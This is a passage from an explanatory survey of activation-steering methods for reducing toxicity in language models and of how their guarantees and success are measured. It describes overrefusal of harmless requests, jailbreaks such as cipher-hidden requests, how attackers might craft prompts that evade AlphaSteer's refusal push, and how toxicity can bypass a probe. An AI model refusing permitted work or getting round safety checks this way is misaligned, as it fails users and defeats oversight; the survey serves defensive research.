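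Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about familiar and unfamiliar names, this time along a difference of means. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a familiar name the value of an unfamiliar one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Giving an unfamiliar name the value of a familiar one removed only 7% of it. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Detoxification tries to remove a property, so the 7% is the more worrying result. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and make up for what the edit removed. A toxicity probe could then classify an activation as harmless while the toxicity reached the output by another path.

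### Returning to the topic during steering

Steering can also lose its effect on the text partway through a response, even while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated subjects at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

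Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they exclude any response in which the model drifted back to the topic without comment. The study also can't show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models.

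The off-topic text seems to trigger most of the restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. The first few relevant words the steered model writes also make further relevant words more likely, but this explains only about half of the improvement after a restart. When they supplied an equally long on-topic opening and left the steering on, the continuation improved less than half as much as after a restart.

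Some of the model's internal features also contribute to the restarts. Setting 26 sparse-autoencoder features to zero reduced the number of restarts by 25%, while zeroing random features didn't reduce it.

This steering applied a fixed adjustment at one layer, with targets unrelated to the question, so detoxification may behave differently. Still, the results show that text can change direction while the steering stays the same. LiSeCo would recalculate its adjustment for each new token, but only to keep the probe's score within the limit. An instruction in the prompt can also work against steering. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the topic whenever it went off-topic raised the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%.

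## What else has been proved about steering?

LiSeCo's theorem covers the probe's score for a single activation. Most other proofs about steering cover other quantities, such as the average activations of toxic and harmless text, the remaining distance to a target, or the effect on unrelated tasks. One result covers the model's output, but it assumes much of what an operator would want to prove.

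### Erasing a property from activations

Even when one probe gives a low score, a different probe might still detect toxicity. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) aimed to change activations so that no linear probe, however it is trained, can detect a property. They proved that training a linear probe on the changed activations gains nothing over a constant guess if and only if both classes have the same mean activation.

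Half of the proof follows from the fact that probes train on a convex loss. With a convex loss, varying the predictions around their average can't lower the average loss. So the average loss on each class, toxic or non-toxic, is at least what it would be if every example in the class got the class's average prediction. For a linear probe, that average is the prediction for the class's mean activation. If the two classes have the same mean activation, they also have the same average prediction, and guessing that constant for every example does at least as well as the probe.

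Many maps equalise the means. Sending every activation to zero is one of them, but it destroys everything else too. LEACE is the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that does the job with the smallest average squared change. Let μ be the mean of all activations, Σ the covariance matrix that records how their entries vary together, and δ the toxic mean minus the harmless mean. For a binary property, the formula simplifies to

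r(h) = h − (w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)) δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE measures an activation along w, the direction of a probe that corrects for unrelated variation, and pushes the activation along the difference of means. Every activation then has the same score on that probe, w · μ. In the earlier example, where the first entry of an activation is toxicity plus informality and the second is informality alone, LEACE removes the toxicity from the first entry and keeps the informality.

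The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose that after erasure nine in ten toxic activations score 1 along some direction, the tenth scores −9, and every harmless one scores 0. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies. Yet a toxic activation outranks a harmless one 90% of the time, and a cut-off at 0.5 would correctly classify 95% of a balanced sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. The theorem also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a property from every nonlinear classifier would damage the activations, unless somebody knew in detail how the data arose.

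Erasure can still change a model a great deal. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of LLaMA 7B to remove information about parts of speech, fitting one layer at a time, as AcT does. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. So the model had been relying on the linear information that LEACE removed.

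For reducing toxicity, though, erasure is the wrong goal. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Surgery* that a model unable to distinguish toxic from harmless text might write more toxic text. LEACE's formula supports this, because it moves harmless activations towards the overall average, and therefore towards the toxic ones.

### The smallest change that matches averages

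Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues keep the condition of equal means but change only the toxic activations. Write μ_t and μ_n for the toxic and harmless means. They prove that the affine map with the smallest average squared change is

h′ = h + (μ_n − μ_t) if the text is toxic

h′ = h otherwise

This is the ordinary difference-of-means vector at strength 1, applied only to toxic text. The reason is that matching the means requires moving the toxic activations by μ_n − μ_t on average, and any variation around that average adds to the squared distance. This holds even if the map isn't affine.

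The result gives a good reason to prefer difference-of-means vectors over other fixed vectors. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also reports experiments in which they beat vectors from principal components and from classifiers on most tasks. But a difference-of-means vector shifts every toxic activation by the same amount, so matching the means can still leave the most toxic ones on the toxic side.

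Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues then add the requirement that the covariances match as well. With Σ_t and Σ_n for the two covariance matrices, the smallest change is

h′ = μ_n + W(h − μ_t)

W = Σ_t^(−1/2) (Σ_t^(1/2) Σ_n Σ_t^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_t^(−1/2)

For a single entry, W is the harmless standard deviation divided by the toxic one, which is roughly the slope of AcT's line. Unlike AcT, the full matrix also corrects differences in how the entries vary together. If both groups of activations follow bell curves, the map makes their distributions identical, so even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them at that layer. Real activations may not follow bell curves, and the map does not correct any other differences in the shapes of the two distributions.

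Matching the covariances as well as the means matters in practice. In one experiment, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues used classifiers to predict people's professions from Llama 2 7B's activations on short biographies, and measured how differently the classifiers treated men and women. The gap was 0.143 originally, 0.139 after matching the means and 0.085 after matching the covariances too. Accuracy hardly changed.

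For toxicity, they steered the last layer of GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Matching means | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
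| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

DExperts, an older method that needs fine-tuned models, did clearly better on both toxicity and fluency. Matching covariances removed more toxicity than matching means, whereas correcting the spread made no difference in the AcT experiments. This may be because AcT corrects each entry separately. Or the covariance map may intervene more strongly, as its higher perplexity suggests, in which case a mean shift at a strength above 1 might have removed as much toxicity.

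Two assumptions in the proofs fail during generation. The first is that the operator knows whether a text is toxic. A half-finished sentence has no label, so Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues steer an activation whenever it is closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one. This rule makes mistakes, so the means no longer match exactly. The second assumption is that the activations come from the same distribution as the training data. The researchers fitted the maps to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every token, and they suggest this mismatch may explain the modest results. The covariance map also needs a lot of data, because each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate numbers to estimate for a model with 4,096 entries per activation.

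A proof that two means match doesn't show that the right examples were averaged, so the means may be poor targets. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, object that transport methods count every example equally, however weakly it expresses the concept. They give more weight to examples with a large estimated influence on how the model handles the concept, and report better results on toxicity than existing transport methods.

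### An early result: prompts as controls

Control theory studies how to bring a changing system to a desired state. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Taming AI Bots*, before most of the work on activation steering. They treated the recent text as the state, which changes with each new token, and used the prompt to control the model without modifying its activations.

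They define a meaning as a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. For example, a toxicity scorer with a cut-off divides all sentences into two such sets. Their main conclusion is that a well-trained model can reach any meaning from some prompt, though perhaps with small probability. Under further conditions, a suitable prompt can make reaching it almost certain.

This guarantee favours the attacker, because it implies that a determined user could get such a model to produce toxic text by prompting alone. Soatto and colleagues add that a designer can build safeguards into the step that picks the next token, to keep the text out of an undesirable region. Their conclusions rest on idealised definitions of a meaning and of a well-trained model, and they call the work a provisional first attempt. They don't estimate how often any real model will write something toxic.

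### PID steering: layers as time steps

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, moved the control inside the model and treated its layers as successive moments in time. The quantity to control is e(k), the mean harmless activation minus the mean toxic activation at layer k. Adding a vector u(k) to the toxic activations changes it according to

e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + d(k)

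where the matrix A(k) describes how the layer passes on a small difference, and the disturbance d(k) collects everything this linear description misses.

Activation Addition and difference-of-means steering choose u(k) in proportion to e(k). Control theory calls this a proportional controller, and its well-known weakness is that it reacts only to an error that already exists. If e is a single number and each layer adds a disturbance of 1 to it, removing half the error at each layer gives e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + 1, which settles at 2. Removing all of the error still leaves 1, because the next layer adds 1 again. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove that some error remains whenever the disturbance settles at a value other than zero.

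Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard tool in industry. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms in

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i (e(0) + … + e(k−1)) + K_d (e(k) − e(k−1))

The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the error is gone. In the example, with a starting error of e = 4 and K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0, the error falls below zero after seven layers, reaches about −0.26, and then settles at zero. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and reduces such overshoots.

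The theorems match this picture. If A(k) is bounded and the gains K_p and K_i satisfy a stability condition, the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. Adding a derivative term with a small enough gain K_d preserves this cancellation and does not increase the first overshoot. In a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error levelled off above zero under proportional steering and came close to zero under PID steering. In the simple example, the cancellation is exact only if the disturbance is steady, and in a real model with a few dozen layers the disturbance may not settle before the last layer.

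Even if the theorems apply perfectly, they guarantee only that two averages are equal. LEACE and mean matching use the same condition, so the objections to those methods apply here too. The method also involves less feedback than its name suggests, because Nguyen, Vu and colleagues calculate the vectors u(k) from training examples and then add them unchanged while the model writes. The controller corrects errors in the training averages but does not react to the text in progress.

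In the paper's toxicity test, PID steering cut the share of toxic continuations roughly eightfold, from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. The paper reports the same reduction under its language-model judges, but its results show smaller ones. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as judge, toxicity fell 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama, and with a second judge it fell 4.2-fold and 3.2-fold. The gain over a difference of means fitted layer by layer was also small compared with the variation between runs. On Gemma, the toxic share was 0.51% with PID steering and 0.68% with the difference of means, each with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Wikipedia perplexity on Gemma rose by 1.24, slightly above the limit of 1 used in the AcT experiments.

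### Planning across layers with linear optimal control

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, by Skifstad, Yang and Chou, presents Activation-LQR, which does adjust to the current text. At each layer it measures the strength of a feature, v · h, where v is the difference of means scaled to length 1. The target strength β is a chosen multiple of the difference's length before scaling. The smallest change that reaches the target is (β − v · h)v, which is LiSeCo's push with v in place of the probe.

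Skifstad and colleagues don't apply that push directly. They first approximate each layer by a matrix, which describes how it responds to small changes around the average harmless activation. With linear layers, a classical formula finds the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the targets and squared push lengths over all layers together. The result is

u = (β − v · h)Kv

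where K is a matrix for each layer, calculated in advance. It takes into account what the later layers will do to the push, which LiSeCo ignores. In exchange, the activation no longer lands exactly on the target.

Using one K for all text makes sense only if a layer responds similarly to different inputs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Gemma 2 2B's early and late layers reached about 0.8 for arbitrary prompts. But the middle layers, where steering usually works best, reached only around 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject.

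The main theorem bounds the distance D(k) between the activation at layer k and the average harmless activation there:

D(k) ≤ |Φ(k,1)| D(1) + Σ |Φ(k,i+1)| (ε(i) + ½L(i)D(i)²)

The sum runs over the earlier layers. Φ(k,i) describes how the controlled layers carry a deviation from layer i to layer k. ε(i) is the mismatch between the average activations and a path the model would actually follow, and L(i) measures how far a layer departs from its linear approximation. The bound stays small if the controlled layers shrink deviations fast enough. A corollary applies the same reasoning to the feature strength.

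An inequality of this kind would be useful if sound, but it wouldn't guarantee that the tested method works. Nobody knows the true values of L, so Skifstad and colleagues estimated them from samples. The bound held in ten trial runs on Gemma 2 2B, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it will hold for the next prompt. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the average harmless activation. The controller in the formula for u responds only to the shortfall along v, so the bound doesn't directly cover it.

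Skifstad and colleagues tested several control methods on 5,000 continuations per model. Each cell gives the share of toxic continuations, followed by output perplexity.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% / 9.0 | 5.14% / 6.7 | 3.26% / 8.3 |
| AcT with difference of means | 0.50% / 8.7 | 0.72% / 7.9 | 3.64% / 10.0 |
| PID steering | 0.86% / 8.2 | 0.70% / 7.6 | 3.52% / 9.0 |
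| PID with live feedback | 0.80% / 11.7 | 0.66% / 8.1 | 0.60% / 8.2 |
| ODESteer | 0.58% / 11.6 | 0.70% / 8.7 | 0.68% / 10.8 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18% / 12.3 | 0.12% / 8.4 | 0.12% / 9.0 |

Activation-LQR reduced toxicity the most on all three models, by factors of 23, 43 and 27. On Qwen 2.5 32B, it reduced toxicity by a factor of 17. These results are excellent, though only the 43-fold reduction falls in the range Skifstad and colleagues state, which is 30-fold to over 50-fold. The multiples are also imprecise, since a rate of 0.12% is only six of 5,000 continuations. On Gemma, perplexity rose by more than a third.

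In this test, PID steering no longer beat a plain difference of means. It did worse on Gemma, and neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen. Letting the controller respond to the live activation reduced Qwen's toxicity to 0.60%. That version also used different targets, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement, but the result fits the criticism that the original controller doesn't react to the text.

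### Steering as a flow

ODESteer, which Zhao, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces one large push with many small ones. As *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) explains, adding a steering vector is a single crude step in solving a differential equation,

dh/dt = f(h)

where f gives the direction to move from each point. If f is the same everywhere, solving the equation for a time T gives h + Tf, which is ordinary steering. If f depends on h, the activation follows a curve. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which applied ODESteer to human values such as those in psychological surveys, solved the equation in fixed steps and used T as the steering strength.

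ODESteer chooses the direction with a barrier function, a function b that is positive in the desired region and negative outside. BarrierSteer also uses one, but makes a single correction instead of following a path. With any barrier function, if b rises along the whole path, an activation that starts in the region can't leave it. If b rises at a rate of at least κ, an activation h that starts outside enters the region once T exceeds −b(h)/κ.

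The argument applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a computer takes finite steps, which can overshoot a sharply curved boundary. It also concerns the function b, which is learned from examples and, like LiSeCo's probe, can be wrong about toxicity even when everything proved about the path is true. In the comparison above, ODESteer reduced toxicity on all three models but raised perplexity on each.

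### AlphaSteer: leaving harmless prompts alone

An operator may care as much about preserving ordinary behaviour as about removing toxicity. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to prove that steering leaves harmless activations unchanged. They use steering to make a model refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past its training. Adding a refusal vector to every activation works against jailbreaks, but also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

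AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λMPh

P is a projection that sends every activation from a sample of harmless prompts to zero, so steering leaves those activations unchanged whatever the matrix M is. The same holds for any weighted sum of them, and therefore for new prompts whose activations lie in the sample's span. M is then fitted by regression so that, for harmful prompts, MPh is close to the refusal vector.

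But an exact projection of this kind often doesn't exist. Once the sample contains more activations than an activation has entries, it will usually span the whole space. P would then have to be zero, and there would be no steering. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat harmless activations as if they were zero along the directions where they are smallest. This makes the projection approximate, so steering moves harmless activations a little. Attackers could also exploit the method, since a harmful prompt whose activation looks like a mixture of harmless ones gets almost no push.

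The approximation worked well against seven kinds of jailbreak, based on 100 harmful questions. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without steering.

| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless but alarming-sounding questions answered | Grade-school maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on everything | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

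AlphaSteer raised resistance from 21% to 97% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 98% on Gemma 2 9B, again with little loss elsewhere. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher. CAST, a method that switches refusal on when a prompt resembles harmful ones, classified every maths problem as harmful and scored zero.

None of this tested toxicity, and the proof doesn't cover whether steering succeeds on harmful prompts. In their own comparison, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that DSAS had a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B.

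### A bound on the output, and its price

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove something about the answers themselves. They sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and define B as the probability of an acceptable answer minus that of an unacceptable one. It runs from −1 to 1. With B₀ for the unsteered model and r for the steering strength, their first theorem is

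B ≥ tanh(gr + artanh B₀)

where the constant g depends on the model and the steering vectors. The formula becomes clearer in terms of odds. Steering multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by at least e^(2gr). If the unsteered model gives an acceptable answer 25% of the time and gr is 1, the steered model does so at least 71% of the time.

The proof concerns the next token. Steering changes the last layer's activation by some vector, which raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. Wolf and colleagues assume that this raises the score of every acceptable answer relative to every unacceptable one by at least an amount proportional to r. The theorem follows because, under the softmax, an increase in relative score multiplies the odds. Enough steering can then bring the probability of an acceptable answer as close to 1 as desired, even against an adversarial prompt.

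The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, which requires steering to favour the right tokens after every prompt the theorem is meant to cover and, for longer answers, at every step. The word "you" can begin a compliment or an insult, so a token often can't be classed as acceptable or unacceptable by itself. Wolf and colleagues also have a version for imperfect separation. They checked the assumption on samples, but no sample can establish that it holds for prompts an attacker hasn't written yet.

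Their second theorem puts an upper limit on usefulness. If P₀ is the unsteered probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, the steered probability is at most

P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + ½c²r²))

Here c measures how strongly steering disturbs the scores of unrelated answers, α is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the question, and ε is the total probability of the tokens outside the T most likely ones. The theorem assumes the disturbance is random with respect to which answer is correct. The theorem holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is only 80% for T = 10.

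Wolf and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that weak steering is worthwhile, because the benefit grows in proportion to r and the harm in proportion to r². The conclusion is plausible, but the second theorem can't establish it. That theorem puts an upper limit on usefulness, which shows that strong steering must do harm. Proving that weak steering does little harm would require a lower limit on usefulness.

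The upper limit is also loose for the values of r that matter. Wolf and colleagues report that α is at most 0.5, ε is typically about 0.1, and values of c between 0.33 and 0.66 fit their measurements. With α at 0.5, the limit stays above P₀ until r reaches somewhere between 2.4 and 4.7, so below that point the theorem doesn't rule out that steering improves the answers.

Their experiments on Llama 2 13B give better support. At a steering strength of 2.5, the model's behaviour on harmful requests and racist statements changed from mostly unacceptable to mostly acceptable, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only moderately. Behaviour followed the predicted S-shaped curve, but g was between 0.5 and 3, whereas estimating it directly from the assumption gave 0.1 to 0.4. The steeper rise is consistent with the lower bound, but the bound greatly underestimates the effect.

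### The guarantees compared

The table also includes LiSeCo and the statistical guarantee of Hedström and colleagues.

| Method or result | What is guaranteed | Main assumption | Is the text covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | The probe's score for each altered activation is within the limits | The probe is linear | No |
| LEACE | No linear probe achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess | The means and covariances are known | No |
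| Mean matching | Toxic and harmless means are equal, with the smallest change | The operator knows which text is toxic | No |
| Mean and covariance matching | Means and covariances are equal, with the smallest change | As above, and neither covariance matrix is degenerate | No |
| PID steering | The difference between the means shrinks, except for a part that steering can't reach | Stable gains and a disturbance that settles | No |
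| Activation-LQR | The distance from the average harmless activation has a bound | Known error constants and feedback on the whole deviation | No |
| Flow along a barrier function | The activation stays in the desired region | The function rises along the exact path | No |
| AlphaSteer | Sampled harmless activations don't move | They leave some directions empty | Only where no activation changes |
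| Wolf and colleagues | The odds of an acceptable answer rise by a minimum factor | Steering favours every acceptable answer by a margin | Yes, under that assumption |
| Soatto and colleagues | Some prompt leads to any given meaning | An idealised, well-trained model | Yes, but to the attacker's benefit |
| Hedström and colleagues | Accuracy rises, with at least 99% probability | New questions resemble the calibration set | Yes, on average |

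## What does steering cost, and how should success be measured?

Steering can reduce toxicity while making the text worse, and a toxicity score doesn't detect the damage because gibberish is rarely toxic. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore discount some of the lowest toxicity figures in their LinEAS paper, including the near-zero rate for contrastive activation addition (CAA) on DeepSeek-7B, where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. On the same model, ReFT, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, matched LinEAS on toxicity at about 2.3% but cut MMLU accuracy from 48% to 36% and raised Wikipedia perplexity from 8.5 to 52.

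### How each measure of quality can mislead

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared the usual measures. They applied prompting, light fine-tuning and three steering methods (inference-time intervention, CAA and AcT) to four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. One task was to write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, and the other was to respond harmlessly to prompts designed to elicit toxicity. A larger language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for success, fluency and relevance to the prompt.

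Perplexity under a second model had a rank correlation of 0 with the judge's fluency rating across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method. One cause is that repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. A text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while a well-formed sentence about a young rabbit dreaming of the sun had 17.5. Fine-tuned models also wrote richer prose, which raised their perplexity even though the text was fluent.

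This result comes from adding concepts, where steered models tend to repeat the concept's name, so perplexity may work better for detoxification. It could also still track the damage from a single method as its strength increases. But low perplexity alone is not evidence of fluent text. That weakens the case for LiSeCo a little, because its main advantage over methods that reduced toxicity more was its near-normal perplexity.

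Among measures that are easy to compute, the type-token ratio was the best substitute for judged fluency, with a correlation of 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Writing the sentence twice halves the ratio. But the ratio measures only repetition, so shuffling the words of a good sentence ruins it without changing the ratio. Long texts also have lower ratios than short ones because they reuse common words.

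A different weakness of Wikipedia perplexity is that it doesn't measure how well the steered model writes. In the LinEAS tests, inference-time intervention lowered Wikipedia perplexity on all four models, for example from 8.5 to 7.7 on DeepSeek-7B, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Steering against toxicity may simply have pushed the models towards the neutral, factual prose of an encyclopaedia, without improving them.

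MMLU answers are single letters, so a model can keep its score and still ramble or repeat itself in longer texts. Macocco and colleagues also object that recognising facts has little to do with style, which steering often aims to change. A large drop in accuracy is still a clear sign of damage.

A relevance rating detects fluent text that ignores the request. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steered models often abandoned the user's question and wrote only about the steered behaviour. Their average coherence score was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Relevance is harder to interpret in detoxification, because the most natural continuation of an abusive prompt is often more abuse. It is also harder to measure. The judge model that Macocco and colleagues used often failed to rate relevance in the toxicity task because its safety training interfered.

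They checked this judge by rating 1,200 texts from the concept task and 200 from the toxicity task themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. Agreement between people and the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 on toxicity, 0.78 on whether the concept was present, 0.62 on fluency and 0.46 on relevance. The raters' agreement with one another was about 0.82 on the 30 texts they all scored. A language model can therefore judge toxicity well but relevance poorly. Nearly half of the disagreements on relevance involved texts that the judge rated clearly relevant and people rated only weakly relevant. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" would define the word "belief".

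### Using one scorer to train and to grade

Cheng and Amo Alonso use the same classifier to label LiSeCo's training comments and to grade the steered text because LiSeCo's limit on activations refers to that classifier's score, and they want to test whether the text also stays within the limit. If a different classifier graded the text, a failure might only mean that the two classifiers score toxicity differently.

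This is the right way to test the guarantee, but it doesn't show whether people would consider the text less toxic. Suppose that 10 of 100 texts contain open insults and another 5 contain veiled contempt, which the classifier misses. If steering turns 8 of the open insults into veiled ones, measured toxicity falls by 80%, but a careful reader still finds 15 abusive texts. The probe learned from the same classifier, so it wasn't trained to treat veiled contempt as toxic either.

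The risk is greater when training directly rewards low scores from the classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues fine-tuned models this way for comparison with LinEAS. On TET, the harder set of toxicity prompts, the classifier flagged 6.6% of Qwen-7B's continuations as toxic after fine-tuning, compared with 15.4% with LinEAS. The lower rate may partly reflect abuse that the classifier doesn't recognise.

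A second scorer trained on different data would expose errors that only the first one makes. Macocco and colleagues chose their training sentences by the toxicity scores published with RealToxicityPrompts, but graded the output with two separate scorers, a classifier and the language-model judge. The two graders ranked the combinations of model and method almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Two graders can still give different effect sizes, as in the AcT experiments, so a ranking of methods is more trustworthy than a claim that one of them cuts toxicity by some factor.

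Two automatic scorers can also miss the same abuse, especially if both were trained on similar comments. Human raters are the best check on this, and they can consider context that a comment classifier lacks. They are slow and expensive, so a sensible compromise is to score every text automatically and have people rate a random sample from each method. The sample needs to include texts the scorer did not flag, because otherwise the raters will never see the abuse it missed.

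### The trade-off curve

Most methods have a strength setting, so measuring toxicity and capability at one strength shows only one of many possible results. Plotting both at every strength gives a curve. It starts at the unsteered model, which all methods share, and usually moves towards lower toxicity and lower capability as the strength rises. One method is clearly better than another if it has less toxicity at every level of capability.

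Suppose two methods give these results:

| Strength | Method A, toxic texts | Method A, MMLU | Method B, toxic texts | Method B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| 1 | 3% | 59% | 4% | 60% |
| 2 | 1% | 52% | 2% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 30% | 1% | 57% |

It makes more sense to compare steering methods at the same loss of capability than at the same strength, because a strength of 2 can be a gentle push in one method and a violent one in another. For example, method A could produce less toxicity than method B at every strength and still not always be the better choice. If an operator accepts a loss of one point on MMLU, A is better because it reaches 3% toxicity while B reaches 4%. If the operator accepts a loss of three points, B is better because it reaches 1% while A stays at 3%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods with and without DSAS in this way.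 The LinEAS comparison was less even, since inference-time intervention was tuned for its best strength while CAA ran at its default.

The strength should also come from different prompts than the final score, because the best of many settings on one set of prompts is partly luck. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a large benchmark for steering, use ten instructions per concept, five to choose the strength and five to measure the result. They combine three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, into their harmonic mean:

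score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. A fluent text that mentions the concept but ignores the instruction would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A similar score for detoxification would keep gibberish from scoring well, although a single number doesn't show which of the three ratings was low.

In the AxBench experiments, stronger steering always made answers less relevant. In the earlier layers, the concept rating also rose at first and then fell, so too much steering eventually weakened even the intended effect. In detoxification, the toxicity rate keeps falling even after the text becomes incoherent, so it can't be used to detect too much steering.

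*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) has a built-in limit on damage, so it doesn't need a search for the right steering strength. It collects activations from examples of the wanted behaviour and finds the distance from their centre that includes 95% of them. At each token, it steers as strongly as it can while keeping the activation within that distance. It achieved the best compromise between steering success and perplexity among the methods tested, though perplexity is a doubtful measure of plausible text. Vogels and colleagues point out that Hedström and colleagues, who steer against wrong answers, did not measure the plausibility of the text.

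### Side effects on other behaviour

A general exam can miss damage to behaviour that is closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word "specificity" for changing only the intended property, and they test it at three levels:

- **General:** fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- **Control:** closely related behaviour stays the same.
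- **Robustness:** the related behaviour also stays the same under conditions unlike those in training.

Goyal and Daumé's main example is overrefusal, where a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests while still refusing harmful ones. They tested five methods on four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples. They adapted the methods to explicitly preserve refusal of harmful requests.

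Every method made every model answer more harmless requests from the same collection as the training examples, by 4 to 32 percentage points. On a second collection, 18 of the 20 combinations of model and method also answered more requests, by up to 57 points, but one method made two models answer fewer, by 2 and 21 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general abilities, changed by at most 8 points in 19 of the 20 combinations and fell by 29 points in the other. On ordinary harmful requests, a safety rating from 0 to 1 changed by between −0.10 and +0.05, but under conditions unlike those in training, the rating fell in all 20 combinations, by 0.05 to 0.30. Steering can therefore weaken a model's other safeguards even when the usual tests show little harm.

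Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models away from statements unfaithful to the source text. They didn't test detoxification, but detoxified models need the same kind of check. A detoxified model should still be able to explain why a slur is offensive or summarise a news report about harassment, and neither MMLU nor Wikipedia perplexity measures that.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviour. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, targeting harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the results on 17 datasets in seven areas. They call unintended changes entanglement and calculate it as

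entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over all the datasets outside the target area. Social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgement changed the most. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. A reasoning test is thus one of the least sensitive ways to look for side effects, although a benchmark like MMLU is the most common choice. The low figure may also owe something to the way Siu and colleagues chose their steering directions, which included a check on how much each direction disturbed ordinary answers.

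Steering against hallucination had the worst balance of benefits and side effects. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was below 1 in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method. In four of those 13, all on Gemma, steering made hallucination worse. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political opinions unpredictably, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Steering against bias did much better, with ratios up to 8.7.

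The entanglement formula squares each change, so an improvement counts as much as a deterioration. It also averages across datasets, which can hide a large change. If one of 16 datasets shifts by 20 points and the rest don't move, entanglement is only 5. A list of the changes in each behaviour is more useful to an operator than this single score.

### AxBench and the case for prompting

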